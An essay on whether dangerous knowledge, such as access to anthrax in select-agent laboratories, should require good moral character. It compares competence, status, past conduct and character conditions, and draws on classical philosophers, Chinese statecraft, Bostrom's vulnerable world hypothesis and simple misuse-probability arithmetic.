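# Should good character be a condition of access to dangerous knowledge, and of control over advanced technology?

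## What a character condition is, and what else gets mistaken for one

A character condition is a rule that gives access to something only to people whom somebody has judged to have good moral dispositions. Whether dangerous knowledge should carry such a condition is an old question in ethics. It involves asking whether people must master their passions and prejudices before others trust them with great power, and who may judge that they have.

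Suppose four people apply to work with *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, at a laboratory that studies it. The director has their degrees, passports, police records and references, and must decide which of them may handle the culture. The director is the gatekeeper, the person or body that decides who gets access. A gatekeeper could decide on skill and paperwork alone. A character condition also requires the applicant to be a good enough person to have access to the bacterium.

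The culture and the skill to grow it are an example of powerful knowledge, meaning knowledge or a tool that lets one person or a small group do very great good or harm. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. The board also mentions that a toxin from the same bacterium stops tumours growing new blood vessels, and so might lead to a cancer drug. Refusing access therefore risks losing such benefits, which are easy to overlook when the material is anthrax.

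Passions here are strong desires and emotions, such as anger, ambition or greed, that can override judgement. Immanuel Kant used the word more narrowly. Formosa (2011), in *A Life Without Affects and Passions*, explains that Kant distinguished affects, such as anger, which are brief surges of feeling that prevent reflection while they last, from passions, such as hatred, which are lasting inclinations that reason can master only with difficulty or not at all. Ordinary English uses "passion" for both, but the difference matters in a laboratory because a technician in a rage may drop a flask, while one who hates somebody has time to plan harm.

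A prejudice is a fixed opinion about people or things that someone holds before seeing the evidence and keeps in spite of it. It can be favourable as well as hostile, according to the psychologist Gordon Allport, whose 1954 definitions Anderson, Coures and colleagues discuss in *The Origins of Prejudice*. Allport counted a mistaken view as a prejudice only if the person resists every new fact that contradicts it, usually with some emotion. A person who gives up the view when new facts arrive had merely prejudged the matter. By this test, a scientist who trusts his own safety routine despite every accident report has a prejudice, and so does a colleague who blames each outbreak on the same foreign country.

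### What "character" means in such a rule

Philosophers usually use "character" to mean a set of fairly stable dispositions to act and feel in certain ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* compares these dispositions to the solubility of sugar. A sugar cube is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. One act does not settle whether a person has a disposition. An honest person may tell a lie and still be honest, because honesty depends on what she would mostly do, across many sorts of situation and over a long time. Gatekeepers find a character condition awkward because they want to know how a person would act with dangerous knowledge or technology before they grant access to it.

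Whoever writes a character condition ought to decide whether it requires virtue or only self-control, which is a much weaker requirement. Greek philosophers placed self-control, or continence, between virtue and vice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*. A continent person is tempted to do wrong but resists, while a virtuous person is hardly tempted. A demand that people "master" their passions, taken literally, requires only continence. That would presumably be enough for a laboratory, provided the self-control lasts.

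The rule also needs to specify what a person is being trusted to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as normally a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another to do a particular thing. We rarely trust anyone with everything. A vain man who cheats at cards might be safe to trust with anthrax, or he might not be, if people who cheat at cards also tend to fake inventory records. Whether they do is a question for evidence. Requiring "good character" without further detail lets the gatekeeper reject people for faults that have nothing to do with the danger.

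### Competence, status, past conduct and character

Four conditions tend to travel together in real rules, and only one of them is about character.

Competence is the ability to do the work properly. The American rule for the most closely controlled germs and poisons ("select agents"), *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires everyone with access to have suitable education, training or experience. A skilled poisoner would meet this requirement, because it has nothing to do with motives.

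A status condition gives access by membership, such as citizenship, employer or profession, whatever the person's character. Past conduct is what the record shows the applicant has done. American law mixes the two in its list of "restricted persons", who may not possess a select agent. The list, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, does not mention honesty or malice. It includes people for their conduct if they have been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison or dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. Nationals of countries that the Secretary of State has found to have repeatedly supported terrorism are restricted because of their status, unless they are lawful permanent residents. The list also includes people under indictment, which is only an accusation, and people who have been committed to a mental institution, which is medical history.

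Character is considered at a later stage. For the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax, American laboratories must make their own assessment of applicants as well. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests asking referees about an applicant's honesty, judgement and trustworthiness, and weighing the good with the bad in a "whole person" assessment. A conviction that is grave enough bars an applicant automatically, but a lesser one is treated as evidence of what the person is like now. Volunteering the facts about an old offence counts in the applicant's favour, and trying to hide them counts against the applicant.

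Suppose one of the four applicants, Ruth, has a doctorate in microbiology and eight years' experience with dangerous bacteria. She is a citizen with no criminal convictions or disciplinary record. She also hates a former colleague who took the credit for her best work, and she would poison him if she were sure of getting away with it. Ruth passes on competence, status and past conduct but fails on character.

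Tomas is as skilled as Ruth and much kinder, but he fails on status alone because he holds the passport of a listed country and is not a permanent resident. Ines fails on past conduct because she committed a burglary at nineteen, though she has lived an exemplary life for the twenty years since. Paul is extremely conscientious but fails on competence because he has never handled anything more dangerous than yeast. A gatekeeper who applied only the statutory list and the training requirement would turn away all three and admit Ruth. Federal officials can also refuse anyone when public health and safety require it, but they would first have to find out about the grudge.

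Ruth's case resembles one in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man named Chester wants to molest children but never does, only because there is a police station opposite the playground. He has done nothing that would justify punishing him, yet something is badly wrong with him. Good conduct under supervision is weak evidence of what someone would do unsupervised, and people with access to a laboratory freezer at night are often alone. Ines presents the reverse problem. A conviction stays on the record even if the person's character changes, as it can, slowly and with effort. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a committee study of security in laboratories that handle these materials, found that the automatic bars on access had no time limit and made no allowance for extenuating circumstances. It recommended broadening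 the appeals process.

Official language often blurs these distinctions. American hiring law, as quoted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), sensibly lists "character" separately from "knowledge, and ability". But another passage in the Code defines fitness for certain government work as a level of "character or conduct", as if either were enough. The advisory board, NSABB, also mixed character with other things in its list of desirable traits. It wanted people with access to select agents to be free of felony convictions, terrorist ties and professional misconduct, to be emotionally stable and of sound judgement, to have a good attitude to safety, and not to be vulnerable to coercion. One can look up the first three. Stability, judgement and attitude come much closer to character. Vulnerability to coercion may not be the person's fault, since somebody could threaten a devoted father's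 child. The board thought the list reasonable but admitted that some items were exceedingly hard to measure objectively, and that it was unclear whether they predicted anything.

One could reply that these distinctions don't matter as long as the people admitted behave well. What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views support this reply. On these views, a person is trustworthy if she is able and willing to do what others rely on her to do, whatever her reason, even fear of prison. Other philosophers insist that the motive matters. A gatekeeper who takes the first view has little use for a character condition wherever cameras and penalties can secure good behavior, and would admit Ruth under guard. The condition is useful, if at all, where such controls don't work.

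### Selecting people and reforming them

A gatekeeper can apply a character condition in two ways, through selection or reform. Selection means admitting those who already seem trustworthy. Reform means changing a person's dispositions before admission, or as a condition of it. The director is using selection if he or she interviews the four applicants and picks the best of them. Taking Ruth on as an apprentice, keeping her away from the culture, and trying over two years to cure her of her hatred would be reform. Teaching Paul to use a safety cabinet is neither, because it improves his competence without changing his character.

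Reform assumes that dispositions can be changed on purpose. Kant thought they could, to some extent. As Formosa recounts, Kant held that nobody can feel sympathy at will, but that a person who often helps others successfully comes in time to care about them. A bolder method, which seems unlikely to be tried with something as dangerous as anthrax, is to trust people before they have improved. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and their stock example is parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the child more responsible.

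In practice, selection and reform overlap a little. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests interviewing each applicant, partly to fill gaps in the file, which is selection, and partly to encourage honesty and discourage bad behaviour later, which is a very limited attempt at reform.

### Having it, using it and passing it on

"Access" can mean different things, and a condition that suits one sense may not suit another. The American regulations define it broadly. A person has access if she possesses the agent or can get it, so someone with a key to the freezer has access even if she never opens the door.

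Permission to use is a separate matter. The contents list of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) has separate headings for access, restricted experiments and transfers. Ruth's approval to enter the laboratory would not entitle her to run any experiment she liked. Under a provision published on GovInfo, laboratories may give access only to people with a "legitimate need" to handle the agent. That need depends on the project rather than the person's character, so someone who studies moss would have no such need for anthrax, however good she is.

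Another kind of control is over who else may have the material. Passing a select agent to someone the sender knows is unregistered is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law has to treat this separately because anyone who can take a little can supply others. NSABB points out that a minimal sample of bacteria can be grown into a large quantity, even outside a laboratory. The gatekeeper holds this control lawfully. As the Federal Select Agent Program describes the process, the federal check comes first, the laboratory then makes its own assessment, which can exclude more people, and a "Responsible Official" at the laboratory gives final approval. That official holds a power that none of the four applicants has asked for. A careful bench scientist may be a poor judge of colleagues, and it would be odd to test the scientist's character closely but not test the official's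 at all.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Whatever the gatekeeper's method, it can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is the admission of someone who will misuse the access. A false rejection is the refusal of someone who would have used it well. If the director admits Ruth and she steals a sample, that is the first error, and turning away Ines is very probably the second. (The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided. In medicine it means a false alarm, but a footnote in the National Research Council report gives it the opposite sense, a liar who passes as truthful, and the sentence to which the footnote belongs makes sense only on the medical reading.)

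A false acceptance can occur even when screeners judge an applicant's character correctly. The Federal Select Agent Program's examples of insiders who become a threat include an impostor who joins a laboratory in order to steal, an employee who gives in to coercion or manipulation, and an employee changed by some upheaval in life. A perfect judge of character would have caught the impostor, but the last employee may have been entirely sound when interviewed.

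With a given test, reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose the test gives each applicant a score. Trustworthy people tend to score higher than untrustworthy ones, but the two groups overlap, so raising the passing score keeps out more dangerous people and more harmless ones, and lowering it lets in more of both. The National Research Council uses an example from an earlier study of lie detectors, in which 10,000 government employees include 10 spies. At a sensitive setting, 8 of the spies fail the test, and so do 1,598 loyal employees. When the same test is set more leniently, only about 40 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. There are so many false alarms because the base rate, the share of people who would misuse their access, is so low. Only a test that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors together.

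The number of people a gatekeeper turns away does not show how often either error occurs. Officials in the American programme had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications up to 2009. The committee said that the screening might have been too lax, or that laboratories might have weeded out unsuitable people before applying, and that nobody could tell which without knowing how many applicants were dangerous.

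### The decisions, in order

Someone who has to set a character condition, or to judge one that others have set, needs to settle these matters, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. What is the condition for? It might serve to make people understand the knowledge soundly, or only to make them use it safely.
2. Is the danger great enough to justify restricting access at all?
3. What do people lose by having to wait until someone finds them virtuous?
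4. Should the gatekeeper select people, reform them, or do some of each?
5. How well can anyone measure character, and how many errors of each kind will follow?
6. Does the test serve the prejudices or the class interests of those who run it?
7. Who keeps checking people after they are in, and how?
8. How do the answers apply to a current case, the AI models that companies open only to vetted users?
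9. Who should control the technology itself, and what should anyone require of them?

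## Say what the condition is for: sound understanding or safe use

The director of an anthrax laboratory who requires good character wants to stop people from doing harm. Several of the old philosophers made similar demands for a different reason: they thought a person ruled by strong passions could not understand certain subjects properly, so teaching him would waste everyone's time and might leave him worse off.

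Sound understanding and safe use are different purposes, and they need different evidence. If bad character spoils a person's understanding, a teacher should be able to find the mistakes by setting an examination. An examination doesn't help predict misuse, and a high mark may even mean that the person could do more harm. Ruth, the microbiologist with the murderous grudge, understands anthrax very well, which is why giving her a key would be dangerous. A gatekeeper therefore cannot defend a safety rule by quoting a philosopher's claim about understanding.

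### What passion does to understanding

Aristotle, in Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his work on how to live well, said that a young man was not a suitable student of ethics and politics. One trouble is that he lacks experience of life, which these subjects draw on. Another is that he tends to follow his feelings, so he will get no benefit from the lectures, because their goal is action rather than knowledge. Aristotle added that it makes no difference whether someone is young in years or only immature in character. His argument about feelings runs like this:

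1. People study ethics in order to act better.
2. People who live by their feelings do not act on what they have learned.
3. So they gain nothing by studying ethics.

In Aristotle's argument here, the passionate student may understand every word of the lecture and still do what he was going to do anyway. The argument does not carry over to subjects that are useful to people without self-control, such as culturing bacteria, which a greedy man can learn and then do.

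Fortin (1957), in *The Paradoxes of Aristotle's Theory of Education*, compares this passage with one in Book VI, where Aristotle considers which subjects the young can master. Aristotle thought they could become proficient in mathematics, but that in metaphysics, the study of what exists and of its ultimate causes, they could only repeat words they did not understand. He also thought they lacked the experience of nature that natural science requires, which takes years to acquire. But an older person could have this experience and still be wicked.

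Fortin also notices that ancient teachers, apparently including Aristotle, still taught philosophy to boys who had only just finished grammar and rhetoric. He looks for the explanation in *paideia*, a preliminary education in skills that a modern rule would class as competence. Students learn to tell a starting point from a conclusion and to know how exact a proof to expect in each subject.

Aristotle thought that one kind of knowledge, prudence, requires virtue. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes it from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve an aim, whether good or bad. Prudence also requires the right aim, and he says nobody can be prudent without being good, because wickedness deceives people about what they ought to aim at. But he also says that pleasure and pain can corrupt a person's judgement about what to do, not about the angles of a triangle. Ruth's grudge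 may likewise have ruined her judgement about what her colleague deserves, but it has presumably not affected her knowledge of spores.

### Maimonides and the calm mind

The fullest argument that understanding requires character comes from Maimonides (1138–1204), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maimonides* calls the greatest Jewish philosopher of the medieval period. His *Guide for the Perplexed* (1904 translation) gives five reasons why teaching should not begin with metaphysics, and four of them have little to do with morals. One is that the subject is hard, and he compares the student to a pearl diver, who will drown if he cannot swim. Another is that human intelligence is undeveloped at first. A third is that the preparatory studies of logic, then mathematics, then physics take so long that most people lose patience. Maimonides observes that a man who is asked whether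 he would like to know how the world came to exist will say yes, but he wants the answer in a few words and would not give up a week's business to learn it. The last of the four is that providing for a wife and children interrupts study.

Character comes in with the other reason, the fourth on his list. One can set it out as follows:

1. Only a person whose character is pure, calm and steadfast can form correct ideas in metaphysics.
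2. Young men and hot-tempered people are not calm.
3. So they will form wrong ideas.
4. A person who goes into metaphysics and gets it wrong is worse off than one who never started.
5. So teachers should keep the subject from them.

Maimonides supports the fourth step with the image of a traveller who falls into a deep pit on the road and would have done better to stay at home. Errors about God were very serious in his theology because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that to worship God under a false description was not to worship God at all.

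The first step is the weak one. Maimonides says that it "has been proved", but the chapter contains no proof, only a believable example. He complains that most famous scholars hurry to the final results, and that some of them, out of folly or ambition, then try to show that the preparatory studies are useless or harmful. Ambition leads to error here because it makes people skip the groundwork. But a teacher can check directly whether a student has done the groundwork. An ambitious student who has worked patiently through the logic, mathematics and physics has avoided the mistake, whatever his character.

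Maimonides says that metaphysics differs in this respect from medicine and geometry. He was a physician, and if misuse had worried him, medicine would have been the last subject he exempted, because medical knowledge can be used to kill. His argument is about understanding, and he limits it to metaphysics, so it doesn't cover what most laboratories teach.

Understanding physics or writing computer code does not seem to require virtue. A program runs or crashes whatever its author's motives, and physics is one of the studies that Maimonides thought should come before metaphysics. But the physicist Philipp Lenard, who won a Nobel Prize in 1905 for his work on cathode rays, later became a fierce antisemite and a Nazi, and he dismissed Einstein's theory of relativity as Jewish physics. He still understood cathode rays, but his prejudice kept him from judging relativity soundly, despite an ability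 that few people could match. So a prejudice can damage a person's understanding of the particular thing it is about. That is a much narrower claim than Maimonides's, and other physicists could see that Lenard was wrong about relativity without inquiring into his morals.

Some traits of character seem necessary for learning almost anything. Plato, in Book VII of the *Republic* (1930 translation), required students of philosophy to have a good memory and to be persistent and hard-working. He also rejected anyone who hates deliberate lies but does not mind being mistaken, and who is not upset when somebody exposes his ignorance. Willingness to accept correction is a condition of understanding, but kind people often lack it and some nasty people have it. A gatekeeper can test for it by showing an applicant a mistake in her own work and seeing how she responds.

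### How prejudice gets into the premises

Maimonides tied calmness to the body rather than treating it as something to look for in each student. He says that a man with a very warm heart is sure to be passionate, even if he trains himself against it, and that a man with warm and vigorous testicles will not easily keep from sin. Other people, he says, are so rash and excitable that nothing can cure them, and teaching them metaphysics is useless. But young men can wait for their blood to cool. He repeats a rabbinic story in which R. Jochanan offers to teach R. Elasar the subject and R. Elasar replies that he is not yet old. He then asks how anyone could speak of such things in front of ordinary people, children and women.

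He justifies excluding hot-hearted men with a mistaken theory of physiology, but he gives no reason for excluding women. A learned, calm and upright woman meets every requirement in his argument, and he still excludes her. His character condition has become a status condition, and a reader who agrees that metaphysics needs a calm mind may not notice the change.

Plato excluded different people. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that women with the right gifts may rule, just as men may. But Plato wrote that tradesmen's occupations had "bowed and mutilated" their souls, and he compared craftsmen who take up philosophy to a bald tinker who comes into some money and sets out to marry his master's daughter. The two philosophers wanted much the same steadiness in a student but turned away different people for lacking it. That suggests they took their exclusions from the society around them, as the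 makers of some modern tests have done. A gatekeeper can check a rule for this fault by imagining someone who plainly has the required quality but whom the rule would keep out.

### Knowledge that makes people worse

Plato's worry about dialectic, which is reasoning by question and answer about what things really are, had more to do with conduct. He said that the people who practised it in his day had become lawless, and he used a story to explain why. A boy grows up in a rich household among many flatterers, but he respects his parents more. As a man, he learns that they are not his real parents. He cannot find his real parents, and he begins to live as the flatterers advise. The parents who raised him stand for the beliefs about justice and honour that people absorb in childhood. When a skilful questioner shows a student that he cannot defend those beliefs, the student has nothing better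 to put in their place, so he follows his desires.

Plato thought the young especially at risk because they treat argument as a game. They refute everyone they meet, like puppies that enjoy pulling and tearing at people, and end by believing nothing. His remedy was delay, with repeated selection:

- Children do the preliminary studies through play, which also shows the teacher what each of them is good at.
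- At twenty, the best of them begin to bring the separate subjects together.
- At thirty, those who pass a second selection start dialectic and study it for five years.
- They then spend fifteen years in military commands and other offices, where their elders watch whether they stay steady under temptation.
- At fifty, those who have passed everything go on to the highest study, the form of the good, and take turns at ruling.

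Plato's only evidence for this is what he had seen of young Athenians, whose behaviour he calls pardonable. Still, he describes a danger that an entrance interview would miss. A student may be decent when he is admitted and lose his principles because of what he then learns. Plato therefore asked for "orderly and stable natures", meaning students whose character would last.

This argument suits subjects that call ordinary morality into question, such as philosophy or perhaps training in espionage. It is hard to see how it applies to anthrax, because learning to grow bacteria does not undermine anyone's belief that murder is wrong.

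### Ability that serves a bad end

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato argued that the most gifted people turn out worst if they are badly brought up, just as a vigorous seed in bad soil falls further short of what it should be than a weak one does. His argument applies to powerful knowledge of every kind. He blamed private teachers less than the crowd, whose applause and anger teach a young man what to admire. A rich, handsome and well-born youth in a great city, surrounded by people who want to use him, will come to believe that he could manage the affairs of the whole world. Plato thought that the greatest harm and the greatest good both come from gifted people, since people of small abilities never do anything great.

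Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a human being is the best of animals when perfected and the worst when cut off from law and justice, because injustice is more dangerous when armed. He wrote that people are born with arms that they ought to use with intelligence and virtue, but can use for the worst purposes. Kopff reports in *"The Man with Arms" at Aristotle, Politics 1.2.1253a34* that most scholars take these arms as a metaphor, but argues that Aristotle meant real weapons. One older commentator, Victorius, took them to be practical wisdom and virtue. That reading fits badly with the *Ethics*, where a person cannot have practical wisdom without being good. Cleverness would fit better, since bad people can have it.

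Put together, these passages give the general argument for safety:

1. The more a person is able to do, the more good or harm can come from him.
2. Which of them comes depends largely on his character.
3. Powerful knowledge greatly increases what a person is able to do.
4. So giving it to a person of bad character risks much more harm than leaving him without it.
5. So gatekeepers should withhold it from such people.

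Unlike Maimonides's argument, this one does not depend on a doubtful claim about how people learn. The first four steps seem to me to be common sense, or close to it.

But the conclusion follows from them only if the gatekeeper can recognise bad character and no simpler safeguard, such as a second person in the room, would be enough to prevent the harm. Aristotle's own remedy in the passage is law and justice, which he calls the bond between people in states, and he does not propose examining anyone's character.

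Expertise is a poor substitute for good character as a condition of access. In *The Perfectibility of Man*, Passmore (2000) points out that a person can be a perfect forger or a perfect torturer, so perfection in a task is no sign of goodness. He adds that Plato's rulers would be unsafe if they were merely good at keeping order, because such rulers commonly make heavy use of informers and torturers. Plato thought his rulers would rule well because they had seen the form of the good. On his view, understanding this one subject ensures safe use, but studying microbiology doesn't make people use it safely.

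### Sima Guang and Cao Cao on talented villains

Chinese writers on government argued about the same problem when discussing whom to hire. The historian Sima Guang, who finished his *Comprehensive Mirror for Aid in Government* in 1084, discussed the fall of Zhi Yao, a nobleman of the fifth century BC. Zhi Yao was handsome, strong, skilled, eloquent and decisive, but a kinsman warned that he was also inhumane and would destroy the family if he became its head. He became its head anyway, demanded land from his neighbours and besieged the one who refused. His two allies then changed sides and wiped out his clan.

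Sima Guang concluded that people confuse ability with virtue. He called someone with both in full a sage, someone with neither a fool, someone with more virtue than ability a gentleman, and someone with more ability than virtue a "small man". He advised rulers who could not find a sage or a gentleman to choose a fool over a small man, because a fool who wants to do evil lacks the skill, and others can easily stop him. He thought employers get this wrong because they respect virtuous people but keep their distance from them, while talent attracts them, so they tend to see the talent and overlook the missing virtue. A director impressed by Ruth's list of publications could make the same mistake.

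Cao Cao, a warlord who controlled northern China as the Han dynasty collapsed, had taken the opposite view eight centuries earlier. The Han government recruited many officials on their reputation for filial piety and honesty. In a decree of 210, Cao Cao told his subordinates to recommend men for talent alone. He argued that Duke Huan of Qi, a famous ruler of the past, could not have come to dominate his age if he had employed only honest men. He also alluded to Chen Ping, who helped found the Han dynasty despite accusations that he had taken bribes and slept with his brother's wife. In 217 Cao Cao went further and asked for men who knew how to govern or lead troops, even if they were neither humane nor filial.

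The historical evidence is mixed. Cao Cao built the strongest state in China, but in 249 the family of Sima Yi, one of his ablest recruits, seized control of it. But rewarding the appearance of virtue encourages people to fake it. Wang Mang rose under the Han with a great reputation for modesty and generosity, then took the throne for himself in the year 9.

The two men also had different jobs in mind. Cao Cao urgently needed generals and administrators, and he could dismiss or execute them. His policy makes sense where the work is essential and someone can supervise it. Sima Guang's preference for the fool makes sense where one talented villain can do irreparable damage before anybody intervenes. Work with anthrax is much closer to this second case, but even there his preference guards only against bad motives, and Paul, the conscientious novice, could still start an outbreak by accident.

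### Averroes on the thirsty man

Averroes (1126–1198), also called Ibn Rushd, was a judge and physician from Cordova. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ibn Rushd* describes his *Decisive Treatise*, the first work in the English collection *The Philosophy and Theology of Averroes*, as an argument for the value of philosophy to Islam. Critics said that philosophy had led some Muslims astray. Averroes agreed that not everyone should study it, and he named two qualifications: natural intelligence, and moral virtue together with religious integrity. His word for integrity was the one Islamic lawyers used for a witness's probity, so as a judge he was used to assessing it.

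He refused to go any further than that. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Philosophy is good for people who are qualified to study it, and religious law in fact calls on them to do so.
2. When a student goes wrong, the cause is a lack of ability, badly ordered study, domination by his passions, the want of a teacher, or some mixture of these.
3. So the harm is accidental to philosophy and does not come from its nature.
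4. Accidental harm to some people is no reason to deny a good thing to others who are fit for it.
5. So nobody should refuse the qualified because the unqualified have gone astray.

Averroes says that forbidding philosophy to people fit to study it is like keeping fresh water from a thirsty man until he dies because other people have choked on water. Choking is incidental to drinking, but going without water necessarily kills. He adds that the study of law has made many lawyers worldly, though it should make them virtuous, and nobody proposes to abolish it.

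He still supported limits on access. He thought that most people could not follow strict proofs, and that writers should keep philosophical interpretations of scripture out of popular books. He also wanted the authorities to keep books of demonstration from people unfit to read them. But he opposed a total ban, because it would wrong the best minds.

The comparison with water is flawed when applied to dangerous materials. Unlike choking on water, misusing anthrax kills other people, who never agreed to the risk. An accidental harm can also be large. If one student in a thousand poisoned a reservoir, the victims would be harmed just as badly whether or not microbiology was the essential cause.

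Averroes's argument still supports a rule about whom to refuse. Other people's misuse may justify examining an applicant carefully, but it cannot show that this applicant is unfit. Like the thirsty man, Tomas, who has the wrong passport, is refused because of what others did. Nobody has asked whether he is intelligent and good, as Averroes would have. For Averroes, refusal also needs a defence, because the person turned away loses a real good, and so does everyone who would have gained from his work.

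### Bacon's method and Bacon's secrets

Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher, approached prejudice differently. In *Novum Organum* (1620) he described four kinds of "idols", or sources of error in the human mind. Some belong to human nature, such as the habit of noticing cases that fit what we already believe. Others come from a person's temperament and education, from the loose use of words, or from grand philosophical systems. He also wrote that people more readily believe what they would like to be true.

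Maimonides would have waited for a calmer student, but Bacon wanted a better procedure, in which the investigator collects instances in order, looks for the ones that count against a theory, and reaches general conclusions only by degrees. He compared his method to a pair of compasses, which lets almost anyone draw a circle that would take a steady and practised hand to draw freehand. If he was right, a character condition for understanding nature is mostly unnecessary, because the method makes up for the investigator's faults.

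The scientific method can prevent error only if the investigator follows it. It does not save someone who makes up observations from error, and scientists catch such a person, when they do, because others repeat the work. The method relies less on each person's honesty than on having many people who can check the work.

Bacon was less consistent about safe use. In *Novum Organum* he dismissed the fear that people would turn the sciences to wickedness or luxury. He replied that one could say the same of wit, courage, strength and wealth, and that sound reason and true religion would govern the use of the new power. But in *New Atlantis*, a story published soon after his death in 1626, the scientists of an imaginary island meet to decide which of their discoveries to publish and which to withhold, and they all swear an oath of secrecy. They reveal some of the secrets to the state and keep others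 even from it.

This kind of secrecy weakens the check that made the method work, because outsiders cannot repeat experiments they do not know about. A laboratory that admits very few people for safety reasons has the same problem, and needs to find reviewers among the people it has admitted.

The island's scientists must also decide whether to release a discovery, and Bacon asks them to take an oath. His compasses are no use for this decision. It is a question about what to do, and Aristotle thought vice distorts the mind on such questions. A vain scientist might publish for the glory, and one who despised the public might conceal a cure. So the old argument that understanding requires good character is most convincing for the person who decides what others may know, even though it fails for the person doing the experiments.

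## Estimate whether the danger justifies restricting access

Zhi Yao, Sima Guang's example of talent without virtue, needed an army to do his damage, and he destroyed his own clan. Modern writers say the argument for safety is more urgent now because one government, or even one person, can do so much harm. Whether the danger justifies restricting access is partly a matter of arithmetic, which supports character tests less than one might expect.

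### Old passions and new powers

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, was answering the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had hoped that scientific discoveries would make people happier. Russell argued roughly like this:

1. Science gives people more power to get what they want, but it does not change what they want.
2. Railways, telegraphs and factories put most of the new power in the hands of large organised groups, chiefly nations, and of the few people who lead them.
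3. The strongest passions of such groups are hatred of other groups and rivalry with them.
4. So, for the time being, science does harm by making rulers more powerful.

Russell compared people to dogs, which overeat when food is plentiful because they inherited from wolves an appetite suited to scarce food. He thought people have likewise inherited more rivalry than is safe in an industrial society. The third step of his argument is the weakest. He wrote it six years after the First World War and supported it mostly with remarks about nationalism and big business.

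Russell concluded that "science is no substitute for virtue", but his argument gives little support to a character test for laboratory staff. He thought selfish people do less damage than public-spirited ones. A chemist who loyally makes poison gas for his government might well impress a director who values loyalty, and Russell would have worried more about the government than about the chemist.

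The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are more concerned with individuals. They say that for most of the 150,000 years humans have existed, people lived in small groups and had tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Evolution therefore probably made us care about our relatives, our neighbours and the near future. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017) they add that we feel about as much sympathy for one sufferer as for a hundred, and that killing from a distance is easier because the killer sees no blood. On this view, our moral dispositions no longer match our technology. They call this a hypothesis, and it is plausible.

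They also claim that harming people is easier than helping them to the same extent, because a life depends on many conditions and a killer has to remove only one. Most drivers, for example, could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many at once.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) called the claim absurd. He pointed to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who tackled a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009, and to the vaccination campaign that ended smallpox. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied that people very rarely get a chance like Schuringa's. They added that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to cover every country, while a coordinated release of the virus in every major airport would cause a global epidemic much faster.

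They seem right about how often the opportunities come. But their driver example shows that ease of causing harm is not enough to justify a character condition. Millions of people could drive into a crowd, but hardly any do, and governments license drivers mainly on competence. The case for restricting access has to rest on how many people a single misuser could kill.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,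 which are hard to make, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the world economy shrinking by half for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

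The danger from individuals comes from the few people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them, a group Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". Some might act from hatred or delusion, and others just to see what would happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a future invention will be, so nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a hundred, or a hundred thousand to cause devastation. Halving their number prevents the disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required could fall anywhere within a range of four powers of ten, and each power is equally likely, the chance that it lies between the two totals is about 8%.

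### The chance that somebody misuses it

Suppose that N people have access to something dangerous, and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability m of misusing it. The chance that a particular person does not misuse it is 1 − m. The chance that none of them does is (1 − m) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one misuse is:

1 − (1 − m)^N

The table shows what happens when m is 1 in 10,000, and when some moral improvement halves it.

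| People with access | Chance of at least one misuse, m = 1 in 10,000 | The same, with m halved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | about 0.5% |
| 1,000 | about 10% | about 5% |
| 10,000 | about 63% | about 39% |
| 1,000,000 | almost certain | almost certain |

With a million users, we should expect about 100 misuses, or 50 after the improvement. The improvement is well worth having if each misuse does limited harm, but nearly worthless if a single misuse would be a catastrophe. To bring the chance of even one misuse among a million users down to 1%, m would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

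The risk also grows with time. If each person's chance of misuse, m, is 1 in 10,000 per year, then 100 people with access for thirty years have about a 26% chance of at least one misuse between them.

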